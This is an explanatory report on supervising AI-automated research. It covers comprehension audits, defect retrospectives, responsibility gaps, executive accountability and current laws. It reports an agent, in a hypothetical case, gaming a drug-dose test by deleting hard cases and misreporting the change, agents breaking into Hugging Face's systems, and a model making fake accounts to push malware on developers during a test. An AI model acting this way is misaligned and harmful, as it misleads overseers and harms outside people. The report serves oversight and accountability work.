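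Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months, in which a failure would not oblige the company to pause anything. Two auditors would grade each team separately before comparing results, and Bodkin and colleagues want them to agree at least 90% of the time. They chose 22 audits to give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of contributions would fail. If the auditors recognised only 60% of failures, that chance would drop to 74%.

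Because outright failures may be rare, the auditors would also count smaller gaps in understanding. The authors admit that if the auditors found nothing, nobody could tell whether the staff understood everything or the audit didn't work. The company could help resolve this by running a few mock audits, in which volunteers spend a day studying a contribution they had never worked on and then defend it. The auditors wouldn't be told which teams were real. If they passed most of the volunteers, a clean result for the real teams would be only weak evidence that those teams understood their work.

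### Cramming

Mock audits would also address the most obvious objection, that people will study just before the meeting. Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent this with short notice and unplanned follow-up questions. They also forbid companies from punishing individuals for the results, which reduces the temptation to cheat. But they don't say how short the notice should be, and a few days may be enough time to learn a small contribution.

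Studying for an audit does some good, because it leaves the company with people who understand that piece of work. But it doesn't improve anyone's understanding of the other contributions. If a company makes 500 contributions in a quarter and 17 teams cram successfully for their audits, the auditors will think that staff understand all 500.

Auditors are therefore supposed to look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it, such as notes on why it rejected an alternative. This evidence is getting weaker, because an agent can write thoughtful notes about a decision that no person thought about. Answers to follow-up questions are harder to fake. The team in the fictional case gave a good general account of its program and was caught only when it was asked to show the code.

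The prospect of an audit may also make people more careful the rest of the time. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. This benefit is plausible but depends on people thinking an audit is likely. With 17 audits for 500 contributions, each contribution has about a 3% chance of being audited.

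### Captured auditors

An auditor who depends on a company may go easy on it. This concern has become more pressing since September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR access similar to an employee's. That month, more than 200 people signed an open letter calling on all leading AI companies to embed independent evaluators (listed on Transluce's *Governance* page).

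Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR clearly is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. By METR's own account, some of its staff also have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

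Under the terms of METR's work, Anthropic could veto or redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, reviewers who know a company can block publication may write more cautiously from the start, and readers have no way to check whether they did.

Comprehension audits would have the same weakness, and perhaps a worse one. Auditors can fail a contribution, but the company's own engineering and research leaders have to enforce the resulting pause, and the auditors only monitor whether they do. There are also few leading AI companies, so an auditor who loses one as a client loses a large part of the market. The strongest protection Bodkin and colleagues suggest is a law that stops companies from choosing their auditors. The shortage of qualified auditors would make that hard to staff, but without something like it,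 Gyges's criticism seems mostly right. A company's leaders could still learn something they want to know from a voluntary audit, but it would be much less useful for stopping leaders who want to go ahead anyway.

### Cost and competitive pressure

Auditors do most of the work in an audit. In the pilot, four employees would attend each 90-minute meeting, for a total of 132 employee hours across 22 audits. The auditors would need about 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 per audit.

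The pause is the larger burden, and Bodkin and colleagues don't estimate it. If the failed contribution is a chart-drawing tool, the delay will matter little. If it is part of the training recipe for the next model, the pause could hold up the whole release while competitors carry on. The company would then have a strong reason to weaken the audit. It could narrow the definition of a critical gap or press for conditional passes without publicly abandoning its commitment.

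The authors reply that companies should publish regular reports on the results, and that leaders have their own reasons to keep track of what their staff are building. Leaders do have such reasons, but these haven't yet prompted any leading company to publish a measure of its staff's understanding. The authors also accept that an external requirement for all competing companies would be the strongest answer. Until such a requirement exists, a company could at least agree in advance which releases it would stop after a failure.

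### Tracing mistakes that passed review

Someone can understand a contribution and still miss an error in it, so a company also needs to look at results. Chan and colleagues (March 2026) propose "oversight effectiveness retrospectives." In these, a company takes a random sample of its agents' work, such as code changes, analyses of experiments, and logs of how an agent monitored a training run. For each item, it records whether a person reviewed it and how closely, how much AI helped with the review, what defects were found, how serious they were, and when someone noticed them.

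The table shows possible results for an invented company that samples 1,000 changes from each of two quarters and counts the defects found within 60 days.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught in review | 150 | 60 |
| Defects found after review but before use | 30 | 20 |
| Defects found in use | 20 | 30 |
| Share of known defects that passed review | 25% | 45% |
| Median time unnoticed, for defects that passed review | 6 days | 20 days |

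Nearly half of the known defects now get past the reviewers, but 50 defects passed review in both quarters. The reviewers may have got much worse, or the agents may have stopped making the mistakes that are easy to see. The company could find out by giving reviewers some old changes with known defects. If they catch as many as reviewers did before, the change is in the agents. Either way, the company has a new problem, because more defects are reaching use and they stay hidden for longer.

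Without the 60-day limit, recent work would look better than old work only because its defects have had less time to surface. Sixty days is probably enough for most bugs in ordinary code but too short for a flaw in training data, which might show up only in the next model.

Comparing reviewed work with unreviewed work can make review look harmful. If the company sends its riskiest changes to two reviewers, those changes may well have more defects than the ones nobody read. The company could avoid this problem by randomly choosing some moderate-risk changes for a second review and measuring how many more defects that review prevents.

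One way to estimate how many defects go unnoticed is to have two people check the same sample separately. Suppose one finds 30 defects, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second person found 40% of the first person's defects, so their 20 are probably about 40% of all the defects, which would make the total about 50. Together they have found 38, leaving about 12 that neither found. If both tend to miss the same kinds of defect, the true number is higher, so it helps to pick two people with different backgrounds.

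Chan and colleagues consider retrospectives the most laborious of their oversight measures. People often write part of a change themselves and leave the rest to an agent, so the company has to label who wrote each part. Researchers may also disagree about whether an analysis is flawed or just debatable. Companies will define defects and reviews differently, so the figures are more useful for tracking one company over time than for ranking several.

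They also suggest cheaper measures. Software could record how much time researchers spend checking agents' work, and a short survey attached to each major approval could ask whether an AI system wrote the options that people chose from. These measures show how much supervision takes place but not whether it helps. To test whether it helps, a company can compare how well AI systems do the same research tasks with and without human supervision. If they do better with it, the supervision is helping. A company can also instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in a copy of the company's research environment and count how often its safeguards catch the sabotage, although an AI system acting on instructions may behave differently from one that misbehaves on its own.

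Bodkin and colleagues object that retrospectives find problems late and give no rule for when a company must stop. Both points are fair, but retrospectives could supply evidence that the audit lacks, because the pilot's planned outcomes don't include whether teams that pass make fewer serious mistakes. A company that ran both audits and retrospectives could wait a year and compare the defects in contributions that passed with those in contributions that failed. If there were no difference, the auditors would probably have been grading how well people talk about their work, and it would be hard to justify pausing a release over a failed audit.

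## Who is accountable when automated research goes wrong

Audits and careful review will miss some flaws, and someone has to answer for any harm they cause. A hypothetical case shows how many people could be held accountable.

A research lead at an AI company asks an agent to speed up a test of how often the company's new model gives a wrong drug dose. The test has 1,000 conversations, and the model makes an error in 60 of them, or 6%. The agent deletes the 100 longest conversations because they take the most time. Those contain 50 of the errors, so the measured rate drops to 10 in 900, or 1.1%, which is below the company's release limit of 2%. In its summary, the agent writes only that it removed slow test cases. A reviewer with 60 changes to approve that day reads the summary and approves the change. The chief research officer sees a rate of 1.1% and releases the model, and some patients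 take the wrong dose. The agent runs on a model that the company rents from a supplier.

"Who is responsible for this?" can mean who is accountable, who is to blame or who is liable. An accountable person has to explain what happened and put it right, which here means restoring the test, withdrawing the model and warning patients. People are morally to blame if they did something wrong, which normally requires that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and could have done otherwise. Legal liability is what a court or regulator can impose, such as damages, a fine or prison.

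Blame for a failure, the duty to explain and repair it, and legal liability for it often fall on different parties. A manager who takes over a project a week after a flawed release has to explain and repair the flaw but isn't to blame for it. A court can make a company pay for an employee's negligence even if no manager did anything wrong.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible in the usual sense. When an ordinary machine fails, we hold the manufacturer responsible if the operator followed the manual, and the operator responsible if not. Both judgements assume that somebody could have predicted and controlled what the machine did. A machine that keeps learning can develop behaviour that neither the manufacturer nor the operator could predict. Matthias concluded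 that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

Everyone in the invented case has an excuse of this kind. The research lead asked for a faster test and didn't expect to lose the hardest questions. The reviewer didn't know what the agent had deleted, and the supplier had never seen the test. The agent made the change, but an AI system can't be held accountable for it.

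The excuses are weaker than they look, because people can predict a kind of mistake without predicting the particular one. Nobody could have known that the agent would delete those 100 conversations. But people who work with agents know that they sometimes damage a test while pursuing some other goal, and comparing the old and new tests would have exposed the problem. Similarly, the owner of a dog known to bite is at fault for leaving the gate open, even if they can't predict whom it will bite next.

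Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2021) argues that people hold each other responsible in several ways, some of which remain available when a machine causes harm. For example, we can demand an explanation from the research lead without first proving that the lead deserves punishment.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) take a middle position in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They think the problem is real but that Matthias described only part of it, and they divide it into four:

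- **Culpability:** harm occurs, but nobody meets the conditions for blame.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved can't understand or explain their own part in it. The reviewer can't give a reason for approving the change beyond the agent's summary.
- **Public accountability:** the public can't get an explanation from the institutions whose decisions affect them. The patients may never learn why the company thought the model was safe.
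- **Active responsibility:** people are not aware of their duties beforehand, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil them. Nobody had the job of checking that the faster test still measured the same thing.

They also point out that these gaps come from organisations and laws as well as from learning algorithms. This fits the invented case, in which the company could have closed the last gap by giving someone the job. That gap matters most because closing it would have prevented the harm, whereas finding a culprit afterwards would not.

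Their remedy is "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own moral role. The company met neither condition. The test included long conversations because models make more errors in them, but this reason had no influence on the agent. The lead understood the purpose of the test but not the edit, and the reviewer did not understand either well enough to object.

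### The moral crumple zone

Companies can also close a responsibility gap badly, by blaming whoever was closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), names such a person after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

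One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A valve was stuck open, but they had relied on a light that showed only that it had received the signal to close. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude had to take over in a confusing situation. Bainbridge had described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* 26 years earlier.

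In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) recounts that the person behind the wheel pleaded guilty to endangerment five years later, although the automated system had failed to identify the pedestrian and brake. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver was partly at fault for streaming a television show on a phone. But Uber had previously put two people in each car, and had chosen to leave one alone with a dull monitoring job.

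The reviewer in the invented case is in a similar position. Sixty changes in an eight-hour day leave eight minutes for each. If properly comparing two versions of a test takes 30 minutes, and the other changes take about as long, the day's work would take 30 hours. The reviewer could have refused to approve unread changes, so some blame may be fair. To judge how much, we can ask whether another competent person with the same workload would have caught the problem. If most would have missed it, replacing the reviewer won't prevent the next accident.

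### Comparing the candidates

The table applies three tests to everyone who might have to answer for the release.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Power to prevent the harm | Means to repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who set the task | Knew what the test was for, but not what the agent deleted | Could have told the agent which cases to keep | Can restore the test |
| Reviewer | Had a summary and eight minutes | Could have refused the change | Almost none |
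| Team | Between them, probably knew enough to spot the problem | Could have compared the two tests | Can find and fix the flaw |
| Chief research officer | Saw only the final error rate | Could have cut the reviewer's workload or delayed the release | Can withdraw the model and assign people to fix it |
| Company | Has all the records, but perhaps no employee who has read them | Could have hired more reviewers or slowed the agents | Can also compensate patients |
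| Supplier of the agent's model | Knows how its models tend to fail, but not this test | Could have trained the model better or warned customers | Can correct the model for every customer |

The reviewer is the weakest candidate for accountability overall, even though their name is on the approval. The company is the obvious party to compensate patients, because no employee could afford to. But a company can pay and carry on as before, especially if the cost is small compared with what it gains from releasing models quickly, so someone inside it must be personally accountable for changing how it works.

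In a RAND commentary, the social scientist Nelson Lim recommends that each AI system have one documented human owner, "not a committee", who answers for its performance and failures. Bodkin and colleagues hold the whole team responsible for understanding a contribution, but they make individuals responsible for repairs. After a conditional pass in one of their audits, the manager responsible for the contribution must arrange the remedy, and after a failure an executive must do so. The two proposals fit together if the whole team is responsible for understanding the contribution and one person is responsible for making sure that problems are fixed.

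The person accountable for a release should be senior enough to delay it. If the company made the research lead the sole owner, the lead could restore the test but might have no say over the reviewer's workload or the release date. The chief research officer controls both. The officer is also the most to blame if anyone had warned that reviewers were approving changes without reading them. Without such a warning, the officer is still accountable for the release but less to blame.

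The supplier's share of the blame depends on what it disclosed. It deserves a large share if it knew that its model often deletes hard test cases and didn't tell customers, but the company using the model deserves more if it ignored a clear warning. The distinction between supplier and user mostly disappears at the largest AI companies, because their agents run on their own models.

### Making executives answer personally

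Financial law has two well-established ways to make senior people answer for work they did not do themselves. The first is certification, which the United States adopted in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify in each annual and quarterly report that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it is not misleading, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification is wilful.

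The evidence of the Act's effects is mixed. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that American companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the Act, but manipulated their profits more through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to reach a target. Auditors find it harder to object to such decisions. The Act also changed the rules for auditors and internal controls, so the certificates may not have caused the improvement in accounting estimates. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues (2007) studied a separate order that made the heads of more than 900 large companies certify their accounts in the summer of 2002. They found that the stock market hardly reacted, which suggests that investors learned little from the signatures.

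Ignorance is also a possible defence. Richard Scrushy, who ran the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the Act. Five of its former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to their part in a huge accounting fraud, but Scrushy denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. The chief research officer in the invented case would have an even better defence, because he or she sincerely believed the error rate was 1.1%.

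Britain's Senior Managers regime deals with this problem more directly. It has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who didn't know about a problem may still be at fault for not finding out.

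One case under this regime closely resembles a failure of automated research. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system before it was ready, and many lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, and the bank paid its customers £32.7 million in redress. In 2023 a regulator also fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620, because he hadn't done enough to check that the system's supplier was ready to run it. His fine established that an executive can't simply rely on a supplier's assurances.

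When the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of those it surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. This is weak evidence, because they were giving their own regulator their opinion of its rules. Fines against senior managers have been rare, which could mean that the regime deters misconduct or that regulators find cases hard to prove.

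An AI company could borrow from both regimes without waiting for a law. It could make one executive responsible for the integrity of its safety tests and have that person certify the controls before each release. The executive should have to state how many changes each reviewer approved per day and whether anyone compared the final test with the original, because a certificate that only repeats the 1.1% would achieve little. As with the accounting rules, people might meet the certificate's requirements and move the risk somewhere it doesn't cover.

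### Whether accountable people check more carefully

Holding people accountable would be more useful if it also made them check more carefully before something goes wrong. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues used flight simulators to test whether it does. An automated aid in the simulators sometimes gave wrong advice or failed to report a problem.

The 1996 paper that Bodkin and colleagues cite in support of their audits describes two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But participants reported this feeling themselves, and the researchers couldn't assign it at random, so careful people may have both checked more and felt more accountable. In the fuller 1998 account of the pilot experiment, telling pilots that they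 would have to justify their performance had no clear effect on their errors.

In a later, more encouraging experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) made some students accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, and others for different parts of the task or for nothing. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy followed bad advice less often and missed fewer problems that the aid hadn't reported. RAND's commentary relies on this finding when it recommends accountability as a remedy for automation bias.

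What a company holds people accountable for therefore matters a great deal. A reviewer whose manager counts approvals per day is accountable for speed, even if the job description emphasizes safety. In a review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) concluded that it improves thinking mainly when people know, before making a decision, that they will have to justify their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. A company would come close to these conditions by announcing random checks of reviewers' reasoning, but not by looking for a culprit after an accident.

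Adding another person is not an easy substitute. In a related experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were about as likely as individuals to make errors because of automation. Requiring two people to sign off on a training change may therefore add less protection than it seems to, particularly if each reviewer expects the other to have read the code.

The simulators in these experiments also had reliable instruments, so anyone who decided to check the automated advice could do so within seconds. Overseers of research often have no such quick check. Being held accountable might lead the reviewer in the invented case to spend 30 minutes on the altered test, but it wouldn't give the reviewer enough time to do 30 hours of work in a day.

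### The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face

Two incidents in July 2026 show who is accountable in practice when AI agents cause trouble during tests run by a company or a government. In the first, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing the agents' abilities.

According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI, a customer, contacted the company the next day to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were the intruders, and it said so publicly on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had by then reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

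OpenAI was slow to explain what had happened. It promised a review under its Safety and Security Committee, but Fortune reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR's independent analysis came out.

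OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. For example, Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI* that the company had opened a security incident on 5 July, three days before the main attack began, but the response team didn't know that the agents were communicating with each other. These early signals make it hard to place the attack in Matthias's responsibility gap. Cris Thomas of the software company Semgrep, whom Muncaster quotes, argues that people designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and decided to continue after the warning signs.

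The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* explains why the way people describe the incident matters financially. If the agents escaped despite sensible precautions, the whole industry has a new problem, but if OpenAI failed to isolate its test properly, one company made a mistake and has to make up for it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. As of late July, OpenAI had agreed to neither.

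TechSpot reported that Delangue was not suing. The Record quotes him as believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that he praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. A prosecution would also face an obstacle. A critic quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* points out that hacking is a crime only if done knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. Fortune adds that the law is unclear on whether to treat OpenAI's agents as an extension of the company. Civil liability for carelessness doesn't require intent, but nobody has tested it in this case.

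OpenAI changed its practices. An engineer told a security conference in August that the company was slowing research to improve security. The plan in its technical report includes tighter network access, monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and a central process for responding to incidents.

OpenAI was more contrite about a separate intrusion in June, in which one of its agents hacked an Australian government website. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company apologised on 29 September, admitted mishandling its response, and committed money for cyber defences. A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, notes that the company's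 chief executive, Sam Altman, was absent. The Australian government also commissioned a rapid review that covers criminal offences and duties to report incidents. OpenAI was probably more contrite in this case partly because a government has more ways than a start-up to make a large company explain itself.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. During a test in late July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. One of the project's human maintainers, who had no role in the test and hadn't agreed to supervise it, stopped the attack by refusing the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

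AISI explained itself faster than OpenAI had. It noticed the activity on 28 July and published an incident report on 4 August. The report covered 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI's admission that its design choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

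The suppliers were more guarded at first. In Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026), Anthropic calls for broader discussion of how to test capable agents, and OpenAI stresses that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use. Alspach's *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also published its own disclosure about its model's two actions.

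On 23 October Anthropic and AISI (2026) each published a further analysis, and Anthropic's was much blunter than its August comment. In *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment" and also found that the test's instructions had mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. The tester and the supplier were therefore both at fault. The tester misconfigured the test and ran it without live monitoring, but that doesn't excuse the model's attack on strangers.

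AISI stopped the tests concerned and changed how it runs them. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) lists three changes: staff must justify internet access instead of granting it by default, monitors should block forbidden actions as they happen, and test designers should assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions. On 1 October AISI published an update on the security work it had finished and what remained.

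AISI also had to answer to Parliament through a minister. On 4 September the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, to ask about the Hugging Face incident and whether companies' duties to report such events were adequate. Three days later, in a written statement titled *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament what AISI had done and what it was changing. The statement contains no apology or offer of payment to the developers whose project the model attacked. Narayan judged that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents. If so, these were failures of active responsibility, in Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, because the organisations had the means to prevent them.

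In both incidents the public explanations came from organisations, so no junior employee seems to have become a moral crumple zone, at least publicly. Accountability looks weakest on compensation. Both organisations improved their security, which helps protect future victims but doesn't compensate the people who had to deal with the intrusions.

### Responsibility for AI-produced science

Scientific publishers hold human authors responsible for everything they submit, including the parts that an AI system produced. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, decided in 2023 that a chatbot can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the accuracy and integrity of the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals and publishers, takes the same position.

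Under the medical editors' rules, each author must contribute substantially, help to draft or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. To meet the last condition, authors must make sure that someone investigates any question about the paper's accuracy, and they should know which co-author is responsible for which part. They don't all have to understand every method. Some journals also ask for a guarantor, one person who accepts full responsibility for the work. This arrangement is similar to having a knowledgeable team and a named owner, and an AI company could use it for unpublished internal experiments.

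Authorship rules establish who is responsible for an error, but they don't ensure that anyone checks for one. In February 2024 a Frontiers journal published a paper containing an absurd AI-generated drawing of a rat with mostly nonsensical labels, then retracted it within days. The authors had disclosed that they used an image generator, and the paper had passed peer review. One reviewer told Vice that he had assessed only the science and that the AI-generated figures were the publisher's decision. Each party could blame another, although the rules clearly made the authors responsible.

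The more papers a person is accountable for, the harder it is to check them all. An author who publishes three papers a year can check each one carefully, but nobody could do that for the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in one day. Journals could limit how many papers a person may guarantee each year.

The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* summarises a 2026 essay from the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, that applies the idea of a responsibility gap to science. The essay's concern is that if scientists rely heavily on agents to form hypotheses, run experiments and write papers, no one will be clearly responsible when errors or fabricated results hurt someone, especially in medicine. It also predicts that automating routine tasks will weaken the training of future scientists.

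The essay suggests that institutions create jobs such as AI-validation specialist, teach researchers to detect bias in AI output, and consider strict limits on automating decisions such as who gets funding and which papers to publish. The limits are the easiest to defend because they let a rejected applicant demand reasons from a person. The new job could help, but a specialist who has to approve 60 papers a day would be in the same position as the reviewer who approved the altered drug test.

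## What laws and bills require of human supervision

Neither the European Union nor any US state appears to require an AI company to have a person supervise its research before it releases a product. The strongest laws so far make companies report some incidents and explain how they manage the risks of models they use internally. Bills in the United States would go further, mostly by banning certain research or letting the government stop it.

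| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Must a person supervise research before release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with high-risk duties delayed to 2027 and 2028 | No, and it exempts most research |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary, published July 2025 | No, but signatories must decide who is responsible for which risks |
| California's SB 53 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | No, but large developers must explain how they manage risks from internal use |
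| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, takes effect 1 January 2027 | No, its duties are similar to California's |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Adopted in 2026 | Apparently not, but it adds an outside audit |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Announced September 2026 | It would ban self-improving AI until an agency approves it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Unveiled 23 September 2026 | Not directly, but developers would submit plans before they start |
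| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July 2026 | No, but developers would have to be able to shut a system down |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked 16 October 2026, under revision | Not in the terms reported so far |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any federal bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### The EU AI Act

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", except for testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) also exempts systems and models built and used solely for scientific research. If AI agents at a company rewrite the code that trains its next model and nobody reads the changes, the company has probably broken no rule in the Act as long as that model stays in development.

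The exemption is limited because a company can "put into service" a system that it supplies only to itself. A finished coding agent that engineers use in a European office might therefore fall under the Act. The Act would still impose few duties unless the agent were high-risk, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that agents don't necessarily qualify. The high-risk category covers safety components of certain regulated products, and systems for eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. Building AI models is not one of those areas, so the requirements for overseers in Articles 14(4) and 26(2) would not normally apply to research agents.

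Even for high-risk systems, those requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in June EU governments gave final approval to a delay until 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had separate duties since August 2025. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations, its developer must assess and reduce the risks that may come from developing the model, as well as from selling or using it. This brings some research back under the Act for any company that sells such a model in Europe. But one of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages that are not binding) excuses a company that uses its own model "for purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service and do not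 affect people's rights. It is arguable whether this covers a model used only to build next year's product.

### The EU code of practice

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these duties. OpenAI notes in its blueprint for a US federal framework that American companies have signed it. In the code's safety chapter, signatories commit to "defining clear responsibilities" for systemic risks at every level of the organisation. The board or one of its committees oversees how the company manages these risks. Executives such as the head of research are responsible for managing them. Someone outside research and product development, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how well those executives do so, and someone such as the head of audit checks that the arrangement works. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing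 power.

Of the rules in the table that already apply, the code comes closest to a duty to supervise. It covers loss of control, so a head of research can be responsible for the risk that research agents escape control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control as a risk category and has a section on who is responsible for managing risk. However, an executive can be responsible for a risk without understanding any particular experiment, and the code lets the company decide whether a person or an automated monitor reads a change to the training process.

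### State laws on internal use

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". By default, they must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of that risk every three months.

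California therefore receives some information about models that the public can't use yet. But each company chooses its own oversight mechanisms. A company could comply by truthfully stating that automated monitors check all its research agents and that people read only what the monitors flag.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, but it also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone, so it is unclear whether an intrusion like that would count.

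OpenAI has since proposed requiring developers to notify another organisation promptly in writing when a model gets past that organisation's security without permission and materially accesses or alters protected systems (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. If the first stage of training for the largest models costs $1 billion, as Piper thinks plausible, that is 0.1% of the cost. A company that wanted to ignore the law would probably worry more about its reputation, or about employees reporting it, than about the fine. The law protects those employees from retaliation.

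New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. Under both laws, the state mostly has to trust what the company says. The outside audit in Illinois addresses this weakness, because an auditor can compare the published framework with what the company does. But if the framework doesn't mention human supervision, the company can pass the audit without any.

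California may soon go much further. On 7 December 2026, KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported a package that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight and require emergency shutdown plans. The same day, Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) described the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, proposed by the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Senator Josh Becker. The act would limit the share of computing power the five fastest-moving AI companies could devote to recursive self-improvement, and an independent party would have to verify the companies' monthly safety reports.

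A limit on the share of computing power used for self-improvement is easier to check than a limit on ideas, but it has two problems. First, if the cap is 10% and a company doubles its computing power, it can also double the amount it uses for self-improvement. The bill partly addresses this by having the emergency services office adjust the caps every quarter. Second, it is hard to decide what counts as self-improvement. An agent that speeds up training code may be doing ordinary engineering or helping to build its successor, and the same experiment can serve both purposes.

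### The Human Control Over AI Act

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has proposed the federal bill that deals most directly with self-improvement. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves. It would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, takes these terms from a summary Khanna gave CNBC, so the final text could differ.

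The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency approved the activity. A new agency would write the safety rules, license the training and deployment of models, and set standards for isolated test environments and kill switches. Auditors would work inside every leading AI company and report directly to the agency. In Khanna's summary, the agency would decide when self-improvement is safe enough and set most of the criteria for that decision.

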